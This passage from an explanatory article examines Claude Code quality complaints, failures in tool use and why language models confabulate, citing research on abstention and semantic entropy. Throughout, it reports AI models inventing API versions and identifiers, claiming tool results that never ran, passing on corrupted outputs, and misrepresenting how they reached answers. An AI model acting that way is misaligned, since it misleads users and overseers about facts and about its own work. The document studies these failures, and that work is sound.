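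The signature method also leaves out replies where Claude skipped reasoning. These replies have no thinking block and therefore no signature, so the medians describe only how long Claude thought when it did think. The logs contain about 13 tool calls for every thinking block. One request can include several tool calls, so this ratio isn't a skip rate, but it is a rough sign that requests without reasoning were common.

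### Five transcripts

More direct evidence came from the same Hacker News discussion. A user, JamesSwift, who also felt that Claude Code had got worse, submitted five sessions for Anthropic to examine. Cherny replied that he had read all five. The user's software had requested high effort every time, so the change of default had not caused the problem. Claude had emitted no reasoning on the turns where it invented something, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

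Cherny listed three things the model had invented: a version of the payments company Stripe's programming interface, the end of the identifier for a commit (a saved change to code), and a list of software packages. He said that adaptive thinking appeared to be giving too little reasoning to certain turns, and that his team was investigating. In the meantime, users could change a setting to force a fixed reasoning budget.

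Users disagreed about whether this workaround helped. One said it made a huge difference. JamesSwift tried it and soon sent in three more bad sessions. In one, Claude corrected itself many times before it found the answer. In another, by his account, it made up an answer without doing any research. He concluded that turning off adaptive thinking was not the solution.

### Anthropic's explanation

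On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less thinking, faster replies |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
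| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less capable at medium effort and much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic now calls it the wrong one.

In the second case, a bug in Claude Code discarded Claude's reasoning after Claude had produced it. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its edits and tool calls. To save computing, Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the bug cleared it on every later request in that session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool,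 even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude could still see what it had done but not why, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic's usual tests had shown no harm, but when it ran a wider set of tests, removing instructions one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop.

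Cherny described a different problem from these three, and two of them can't explain it. JamesSwift's sessions ran at high effort, so the lower default did not apply, and Cherny had read them before the short-reply instruction existed. The deletion bug might have played a part, because it was active when Cherny commented. His comments describe medium effort as still the default, which dates them before 7 April. Nobody has published whether any of the five sessions had been idle for an hour, or whether losing old reasoning makes a model less likely to write new reasoning.

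In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), Nolan reported wide speculation among users that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company told her that demand had strained its infrastructure, but that the problems had specific technical causes. It has said that it never deliberately degrades its models. Vanik looked for signs of rationing and found that the estimated reasoning was shortest around 5 pm and 7 pm Pacific time. But there was less reasoning overall during evenings and nights than during working hours, which is hard to explain by daytime demand.

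### Did missing reasoning cause the inventions?

Cherny's finding is suggestive because he could see whether any reasoning existed, which users could not. But it comes from five sessions that one dissatisfied user chose because they went badly. Cherny reported that the invented answers had no reasoning behind them, but he did not report how many correct turns also had none.

The strength of this evidence depends on the missing number, the share of turns without reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, the three inventions would fall on turns at random. With 80% of the turns in those sessions lacking reasoning, all three would land on such turns about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). With only 20% lacking it, this would happen less than 1% of the time, and the pattern would be strong evidence.

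The turns may also have differed in other ways. Thinking decreases as a conversation grows, and a long conversation may cause mistakes for other reasons, such as the amount of text the model has to search. All three inventions were also details that Claude could have looked up. Reasoning can't produce a commit identifier that the model hasn't seen, but it could have led Claude to check, in which case the immediate cause of the error was a missing tool call. Cherny didn't say whether Claude had called a tool on those turns.

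If a lack of reasoning were the only cause of the invented answers, the workaround of forcing a reasoning budget should have stopped them. JamesSwift still saw bad turns in later sessions, which counts against that explanation. But the test was crude, because those sessions contained different tasks and nobody reported whether the bad turns had any reasoning.

A controlled test would replay one turn many times, starting from the conversation as it stood before an invention. A random half of the replays would have a fixed reasoning budget, and the rest would have thinking switched off. Effort, instructions and tools would stay the same. People who didn't know which replies involved reasoning would count the inventions, and the test would record whether the model had looked anything up. It should also include ordinary turns, chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. If the true rates of invention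 were 10% without reasoning and 2% with it, about 140 replays in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Opus 4.6 allows both settings, so Anthropic could have run this test on the original sessions. On later models, users can't force a fixed budget, but they could leave adaptive thinking on, replay the same turn, and compare the replies with and without reasoning. Since the preceding text would be identical, any difference between the replies couldn't be due to a harder question. This would work only on turns where the model sometimes thinks and sometimes doesn't.

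Anthropic's April account does not give the result of the investigation that Cherny mentioned, and no later announcement of a fix could be found. The workaround now has little use because Anthropic limits it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and its newer models always use adaptive thinking. Anthropic also recalibrated the effort levels for Opus 4.7 (*Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, 2026), so the same setting no longer means the same amount of thinking. Anthropic has not published how often reasoning was skipped before or after April, so the problem may have become rarer or more common.

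## Where tool use breaks down

A model with a working calculator needs little reasoning to multiply two numbers, but it has to use the calculator and report the result correctly. This takes five steps, and any of them can fail. The table uses the earlier example, 4,738 × 6,291.

| Step | If it works | One way it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. See that a tool is needed | The model turns to the calculator | It writes the digits of an answer directly |
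| 2. Choose the tool and form the call | It asks for 4738 × 6291 | It asks for 4738 × 6219 |
| 3. Have the call run | The harness returns 29,806,758 | The connection drops |
| 4. Read the result | The model takes this number as the product | It takes an empty result to mean zero |
| 5. Carry the result into the answer | The reply gives 29,806,758 | The reply gives the model's own estimate |

If each of the five steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). An agent that needs ten such answers for one task would succeed at all 50 steps only about 61% of the time.

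Assuming that steps fail independently makes little difference within a single answer. If each of the five steps fails in 1% of answers, then at least 1% of answers contain a failure (when all five failures always coincide) and at most 5% do (when no two ever coincide). The assumption matters much more over a long session. If the calculator connection drops at random in 1% of calls, about 90% of ten-call sessions have no connection failure, compared with 99% if the connection is instead down for the whole of 1% of sessions.

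A mistake at one step can also cause a mistake at a later one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a factory agent about faults at the bonding station. The agent queried a station called BOND-1, which did not exist, so the database returned nothing. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality at the station was excellent.

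### Seeing that a tool is needed

An anecdote posted on Hacker News in late 2025 suggests what a failure at the first step looks like. In *GPT-5 still needs a second nudge for calculation?* (2025), chandlertsien reported that GPT-5 used its reasoning mode on 356181.267*(12+572)/2-6752 and got it wrong. It ran Python code and got the right answer, 103,998,177.964, only when told to "use external calculator". Someone replied that GPT-5's router tries to pick the cheapest model, but a switch to the fast model is an unlikely cause because the first attempt had already used reasoning. The post includes neither the wrong answer nor a transcript, and it describes only one attempt of each kind, so a second attempt without the hint might have worked too.

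*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests such decisions with 3,652 questions that can't be answered without a tool or more information. Each question comes with four prepared responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for missing details, and an admission that the model can't answer. The model's choice is the response to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. On questions that came with no tools, eight open models still chose a tool call between 9% and 67% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 26%, but its test included only 18 questions of this kind.

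Training can improve these choices, though it can also make a model too cautious. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the right response over a wrong one, which cut its calls to missing tools from 19% to 1.2%. When they instead added examples of the right response to a smaller model's training, it made fewer correct calls on another test. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model scored 80.8% on When2Call when its training included a separate reward for the decision to call, and 72.5% without that reward.

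When2Call excludes calculation questions, so it can't show how often models fail to use a calculator when they need one. A model can sometimes do a sum unaided, so a direct answer isn't always a mistake. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, included arithmetic in a set of 2,250 single-step tasks that ranged from 20 + 20 to calculations in the trillions and beyond. By default, the six open models they tested called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, including on hard tasks that needed them. For one small Qwen model, each call avoided reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

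Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would fail a task without a tool, using the model's internal activity before it had written anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. The internal activity therefore contained useful information about the model's limits that the model often did not use. The claim that models "already know" goes slightly beyond this evidence, since the classifier may partly detect how hard a question looks.

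Some models often leave an available calculator unused. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiplications with two to seven factors and an optional calculator. GPT-OSS-120B used it on 61% of the problems and got essentially all of them right. Mistral Small 3.1 used it on 11% and got 29% right. A 512-token cap on replies limited how much working the models could write out.

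A tool can also do harm just by being available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without a tool. When an unnecessary tool was available, the strongest Gemini model in the test lost about a third of its answers, while an open model with 20 billion parameters lost almost none.

### Forming the call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model names the right tool and gives it the right inputs. When Ross and colleagues ran part of it, GPT-4o got 79.8% of calls right, and the eight open models they tested got between 37.6% and 74.7%. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

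*AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts failed calls by what the model wrote. Some replies are empty, often because the software reached its output limit before the model could write a call. Others contain text but no call that the harness can read. The rest contain a readable call with a wrong tool name or a wrong input.

Sun and colleagues saw an extreme case of unreadable tool calls. They told Llama 3.1 8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call.

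Wrong inputs are harder to detect, because the call looks normal and the tool accepts it. In a controlled test of tools like the factory agent's, the model invented 43% of the identifiers it entered over 72 calls. Likewise, if a model swaps two digits and enters 4738 × 6219 into a calculator, the calculator correctly returns 29,465,622, only about 1% below the product the user wanted.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

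A model can also call a tool that isn't there. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes this more common. They chose 296 tools and wrote two requests for each, both impossible to fulfil without that tool. In the first test the model had no tools, and in the second it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

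The main experiment compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on tool tasks with the same data and rewards. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call.

| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
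| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training without tools on school maths problems also raised the failure rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning itself. Their experiment makes this plausible, but the version that reasoned had also learned much more about using tools, as its higher score shows. Some of the increase may come from that learning rather than from the reasoning.

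The requests in the no-tools test also named the missing tool and asked the model to use it, which makes the mistake more likely. The effect was much smaller in newer models that let users switch reasoning on and off. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B failed on 4.1% of requests with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests. With an irrelevant tool available, it failed on 36.2% with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on.

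Reasoning can also prevent this mistake. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that, without reasoning, kept calling a video-analysis tool that didn't exist. With reasoning, it identified the tool as missing and found another way to get the information. So there is evidence that some kinds of reasoning training make small open models more likely to call missing tools, but it doesn't establish that reasoning has this effect in general or in the leading commercial models.

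Yin and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Instructing the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered the rate in the no-tools test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented replies lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Running the call and reading the result

When a tool call doesn't run, the model may answer anyway. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that uses prediction software to advise on 3D printing in metal. In one test, the language model was given a neutral prompt and no access to the software, then sent 505 requests for the software's output. 90% of the answers still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings, and none stated that the software was unavailable. Only 5% presented these as the output of a model or database, so most were unsupported answers rather than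 false reports that a tool had run.

If the call does run, the model still has to judge whether the result makes sense. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this by deliberately corrupting what tools returned. In one experiment, 14 models used a code tool on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each number in the output by r and reversed the sign in half of the problems, where

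r = 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100

If p is 50, for example, a correct result of 200 becomes 300 or about 133, and may also turn negative.

On average, the models gave the corrupted number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved without the tool. GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 93.6% of the problems on its own, accepted the wrong result on 60.2% of those it could solve, compared with 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even when the researchers made the numbers between 2 and 101 times too large or too small, the models accepted 24.5% of them.

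Some models questioned the tool's result in their reasoning, or even wrote down the correct one, and then gave the user the wrong number with no warning. When the same wrong numbers came from the user instead of the tool, the models accepted them much less often.

Real calculators are almost never wrong, so trusting one is usually sensible, and these rates don't predict how often users will get wrong answers. The test is more useful for showing what happens after a model writes the call incorrectly. If a model sends 4738 × 6219 by mistake, the calculator returns a number about as wrong as the mildest corruptions in the experiment, and many models would probably pass it on. Prompting models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools in the study and left accuracy largely unchanged when the tools returned correct results.

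### Overruling a correct result

A model can also reject a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the point on the curve y = ½x² − 9 closest to the origin. The square of that point's distance from the origin is 17. The model's code returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its written reasoning, and it answered 18.

To find out how common this is, the researchers used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to write code while solving maths problems. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's result, and in more than half of these conflicts the model's answer followed its reasoning. The researchers then looked at four models on four sets of problems and found that, in all 16 combinations, at least 15% of the errors came from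 ignoring a correct result.

These are shares of the errors, not of all problems. If a model gets 80% of problems right and 15% of its errors come from rejecting a correct result, it fails 3% of all problems this way.

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has written. For each of the n tokens in the code, they take the probability of the most likely token at that point, pᵢ, and calculate the geometric mean:

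confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Above a chosen threshold, the software inserts an instruction to trust the result; below it, the instruction is to rethink both the reasoning and the code. This method raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

Yang and colleagues found that models accepted tool results too often, whereas Xu and colleagues found that models rejected them too often. These findings are compatible because the studies used different models and tasks. Yang and colleagues set short calculations. Xu and colleagues set long maths problems, in which a model may have already reached an answer before it receives the tool's result. Instructing models to always accept the tool's result would make them reject fewer correct results but accept more wrong ones.

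### Right answers with weaker arguments

All five steps can succeed and still leave the user with a poor solution. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this "tool-induced myopia", where a model with a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In the paper's main example, the task is to find the smallest value of an expression with four variables. Without code, the model looked for the minimum with calculus and then checked the boundary cases. With code, it tried many values for the variables, found none that gave less than 2/3, and concluded that 2/3 was the minimum. The answer was right, but trying many values doesn't prove that the expression can't go below 2/3.

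The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems on which code helps but isn't enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code tool. Average accuracy rose from 37.6% without the tool to 43.3% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, rising from 45.1% to 64.4%.

They then judged the reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with correct final answers. First, GPT-5 compared two solutions by the same model, one written with code access and one without, and chose the one with deeper reasoning and fewer errors. Second, GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. Third, a model trained to spot faulty steps in mathematics scored each solution. On average, the solutions written with code access did worse on all three measures:

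| Average over seven models | Without code | With code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Score for correct steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The differences are modest, and the most striking figures come from different models. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest loss in the comparisons, where its solutions with code won 41.4% of the time, and its accuracy also fell slightly with code. For o4-mini, solutions with code won slightly more often than those without, but they did worse on the other two measures.

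The judgements apply to the written solutions, and a model may do reasoning that it doesn't write down. GPT-5 may also favour solutions that read like a textbook, and counting missing steps penalises a valid solution that uses a different method from the reference. People checked only 70 solutions, chosen because the automatic measures had rated them badly, and found myopia in 54.3%. Solutions with more tool calls tended to have weaker reasoning, but models may make more calls on harder problems.

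Errors in algebra and arithmetic became less common for four of the study's seven models when they had code, so the study does not show that tools make arithmetic worse. But unjustified assumptions became more common for six of the models. A weak argument is a problem for a student who needs a proof, though not for someone who only wants to multiply two numbers.

### What the remedies repair

The simplest remedy is to require a tool call, which fixes the first step and would raise the success rate in the 99% example from about 95% to 96%. A written instruction may not be enough to ensure a call. Sun and colleagues tried beginning the model's reply with the sentence "I need to use a tool for this question", but this only partly worked with the Llama models. Beginning the reply with the opening of the tool call worked better.

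Forcing a model to call a tool helps only if the model can manage the other steps. In Wu and colleagues' multiplication test, Llama 3.2 3B chose to use the calculator on every problem and got essentially none right. Its accuracy was higher, at 13%, when the researchers capped its calculator use at 20% of problems. When a controller raised Mistral Small 3.1's calculator use from 11% to 71% of problems, its accuracy rose only from 29% to 39%.

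Forcing a model to use a tool can also make good answers worse. When Wu and colleagues made GPT-OSS-120B search the web before describing people, places and other entities, 48 of the 150 descriptions that had scored high for accuracy without a search got worse. A calculator carries less of this risk because its results contain no irrelevant or misleading text.

Checking the format of a call fixes some errors in the second step. The harness can reject a call that it can't read or that names a missing tool, and ask the model to try again. It can also check inputs against a list, which would have caught BOND-1. But it would miss 6219 entered in place of 6291, since both are valid numbers. Format checks help even less when the model makes no call. AgentAM's developers added a filter that looks for text resembling a tool call or the software's output, and it blocked only 12% of the answers in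 the neutral-prompt test.

Automatically routing arithmetic to code can fix more of these steps. If a program recognises 356181.267*(12+572)/2-6752 as a calculation and evaluates it, the model no longer has to detect that it needs a tool or copy the numbers into a call. This fixes the first two steps, and also the third if the program reports an error when the calculation fails. With those three steps perfect and the other two at 99%, the success rate would be about 98%. To fix the last two, the program would have to insert the result into the reply, so that the model couldn't misread or replace it.

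Routing a calculation to code works only when the user has already written the calculation out. If the question is how much 4,738 tickets cost at £62.91 each after a group discount, the model still has to work out which numbers to combine and in what order. A router can make sure that code runs, but the code will give the wrong price if the model applies the discount incorrectly.

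## Why a model invents an answer

A model that has neither worked out an eight-digit product nor received it from a calculator often states one confidently, even though it could say that it doesn't know. This is a confabulation, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as something it knows or has worked out. The word does not imply an intention to deceive.

### Telling confabulation from other errors

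Several other kinds of reply can look like confabulation.

| Reply | Example | How it differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip in calculation | The model writes out its working, drops a carry and gives the result | The answer follows from working that a reader can check |
| Flagged guess | "About 29.8 million, but I haven't calculated it" | The wording tells the user how weak the support is |
| Repeated false belief | The model states a misconception that is common in its training text | The answer has a source, although the source is wrong |
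| Lie | The model finds the right product but gives another to earn a reward | The model has the right answer and withholds it |

Some replies are harder to classify as slips or confabulations. A model might answer 4,738 × 6,291 with just "29,814,758". A network does some calculation even when it answers directly, as Claude did with 36 + 59, so the digits have some basis. Whether the answer is a confabulation depends on how accurate that calculation usually is. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly nearly every time without written reasoning, so an occasional wrong product from it is closer to a slip. If a model gets only 5% right, it has almost no basis for eight exact digits, and stating them without a caveat is confabulation. There is no sharp line between the two, and a reader can't tell which it is from the wording of a single reply.

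A model might also guess the right product and then say it calculated it. The number is correct, but the claim about how the model got it is false, so that claim is a confabulation, like Claude's story about carrying the 1. OpenAI would call it deception, which its GPT-5 system card defines as a reply that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". That definition doesn't mention intent either.

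The definitions differ most on false answers that are the same on every run. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. They treat consistent errors separately because these have other causes, such as false statements in the training data.

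This narrower definition excludes false answers that never vary, though the broader one may include them because a model can strongly favour one birthday for a stranger without any evidence for it. Most invented answers would repeat at temperature 0, so the narrower definition would exclude them too. But evaluators can use it to measure confabulation without knowing the right answer.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

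Farquhar and colleagues' measure is called semantic entropy. They ask a model the same question ten times, with sampling on, and sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model checks. The spread across the groups is then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The full version of the method weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it, but simple counting worked about as well.

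The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" 5 times, "It's Paris" 3 times, "France's capital Paris" twice | 0 |
| 4,738 × 6,291, answered directly | 29,806,758 4 times, 29,814,758 3 times, 29,798,758 twice, 29,806,358 once | 1.85 |
| 4,738 × 6,291, with 6,291 always misread as 6,219 | 29,465,622 10 times | 0 |

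Without grouping by meaning, the three ways of writing "Paris" would have an entropy of 1.49, almost as high as that of the four different products. With grouping, the method correctly marks the first question as safe and the second as risky. But it also marks the third as safe, because a model that makes the same mistake every time is as consistent as one that knows the answer. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

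Real errors can fall between these extremes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. When they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered only "2" or "3". The right answer is 1, so all ten answers were wrong, but they form just two groups, so their entropy can't exceed 1 bit.

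Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, including maths word problems. When they compared a wrong answer with a right one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers' group at Oxford estimates in a post that the method needs about ten times as much computing as a single answer (OATML, 2024).

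The method may work less well on models that reason. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images, one of which reasons before it answers. It tested a simpler measure, the entropy of the answer. In the version without reasoning, entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 90% of the time. In the version with reasoning, the figure was 49%, no better than chance, but it rose to 79% when entropy was measured over the reasoning instead of the answer.

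Entropy can miss a wrong answer that came from a rare route. In the invented example where the model answers directly in 1% of runs, ten new samples would include no direct answer about 90% of the time. Nearly all the samples would then agree on the right product, so the entropy would be close to 0 even if the user had received a wrong one. To catch this error, the software would have to compare the user's answer with the samples.

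### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer the best-known explanation of why models guess. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as spelling, from many examples. But facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen.

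To show that this leads to errors, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Any model that writes text can also act as a classifier, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier makes mistakes, the model must make them too:

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates, and pretraining tends to make δ small. When both are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice that of a classifier that sorts valid statements from false ones. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier does little better than chance, so its error rate is near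 50% and the model's is near 100%. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also shows, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and partly does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for that answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave none. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average.

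Developers choose their data, training methods and models partly by these scores. If guessing raises the scores, development will favour models that guess.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model so. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

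This is above 0 only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the guess with a 30% chance now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and abstaining is better. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how much the scoring method matters. The abstention rates and the last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures. Neither model had been told about a penalty for wrong answers.

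| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| GPT-5's mini reasoning model | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Does changing the marks change the answers?

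These figures are also evidence against the last step of the argument. OpenAI replaced o4-mini with a model that scored slightly lower on accuracy and declined to answer far more often, so developers do not always choose the model with the higher accuracy score. Guessing does raise expected accuracy scores, but the argument doesn't establish how strongly benchmarks shape training, which is an empirical question.

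Another objection is that a penalty can't give a model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule, which also penalises errors. A model that is 90% sure of an answer with a 30% chance of being right will still guess when t is 0.75. But some models fail to abstain because they don't act on a usable confidence signal. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as penalties rose, models' stated confidence stayed about the same and remained about as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

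Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested stated penalties in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their work. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt specified the credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for errors. All four models abstained more as this credit rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below 0, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

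They also tried a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so the model would score worse on a leaderboard. When the prompt stated the marking rules, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty. This supports their claim that the marking affects which safeguards look worthwhile, but they tested it on finished models and did not train any under the new rules.

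Smaller models respond much less to the stated marking. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less when t was 0.9 than when it was 0.5.

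Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. Their decisions still hardly depended on the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46 on this test, but its abstention rate on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

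Taking the decision whether to answer away from the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted its reported probabilities using questions with known answers, and had a separate program apply the threshold t. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, and accuracy on those answers rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. These results used adjustments fitted to the same set of questions. When Moon fitted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method sometimes did worse than always abstaining.

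Moon's study is a single-author preprint and doesn't cover the leading commercial models, which do respond to the threshold. It does show that a high abstention rate can come from the wording of the instructions, so it may be little evidence that a model is weighing its chances.

### When a name seems familiar

Incentives may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In the 2025 Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the researchers also found a "cannot answer" signal that is active by default. The model suppresses this signal when a name seems familiar. If it recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, it can still suppress the signal and produce an answer.

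This could explain another of Kalai and colleagues' examples. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title with a wrong year. Kalai is well known in his field, so his name may have been familiar to models that had not learned the title. This is a guess, because nobody examined the internal workings of those models.

The finding explains why a model may invent facts about a minor public figure but decline to answer questions about a complete stranger. It doesn't explain why the model produces one false title rather than another, and it doesn't obviously apply to 4,738 × 6,291, which contains no name. The finding is also about one model, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in others.

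Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a more general mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with no known answer and some where the passage needed to answer them was missing. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference is

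margin = (best answer score) − (best abstention score)

A model is predicted to answer if the margin is positive and abstain if it is negative, and this prediction was correct 97.6% of the time. The margin was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

The researchers then identified the parts of each network that most influenced the margin, typically about 5% of them. Parts in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and parts in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to change the outcome. Strengthening the later parts, even a thousandfold, did little to stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. A small classifier trained on the activity of all these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did.

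The evidence only partly supports Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that invention is a failure of control, in which the model has the information it needs to hold back but answers anyway. Given one answerable question and one unanswerable one, the margin ranked them correctly only 81% of the time on average. The tests also used questions that nobody could answer from the material given, whereas a model that gets an answerable question wrong may have no internal sign of the error.

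### Does missing reasoning lead to more invention?

If a model has a weak internal signal that it can't answer a question, reasoning might help it use that signal. The fairest test is to run the same model on the same questions with thinking on and off. The most recent such comparison, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), had Qwen3 models check other text for invented claims. With thinking on, the models detected more of the invented claims in one of the test sets and were less likely to answer that they were uncertain. Being less likely to express uncertainty could be a drawback when a model lacks the facts.

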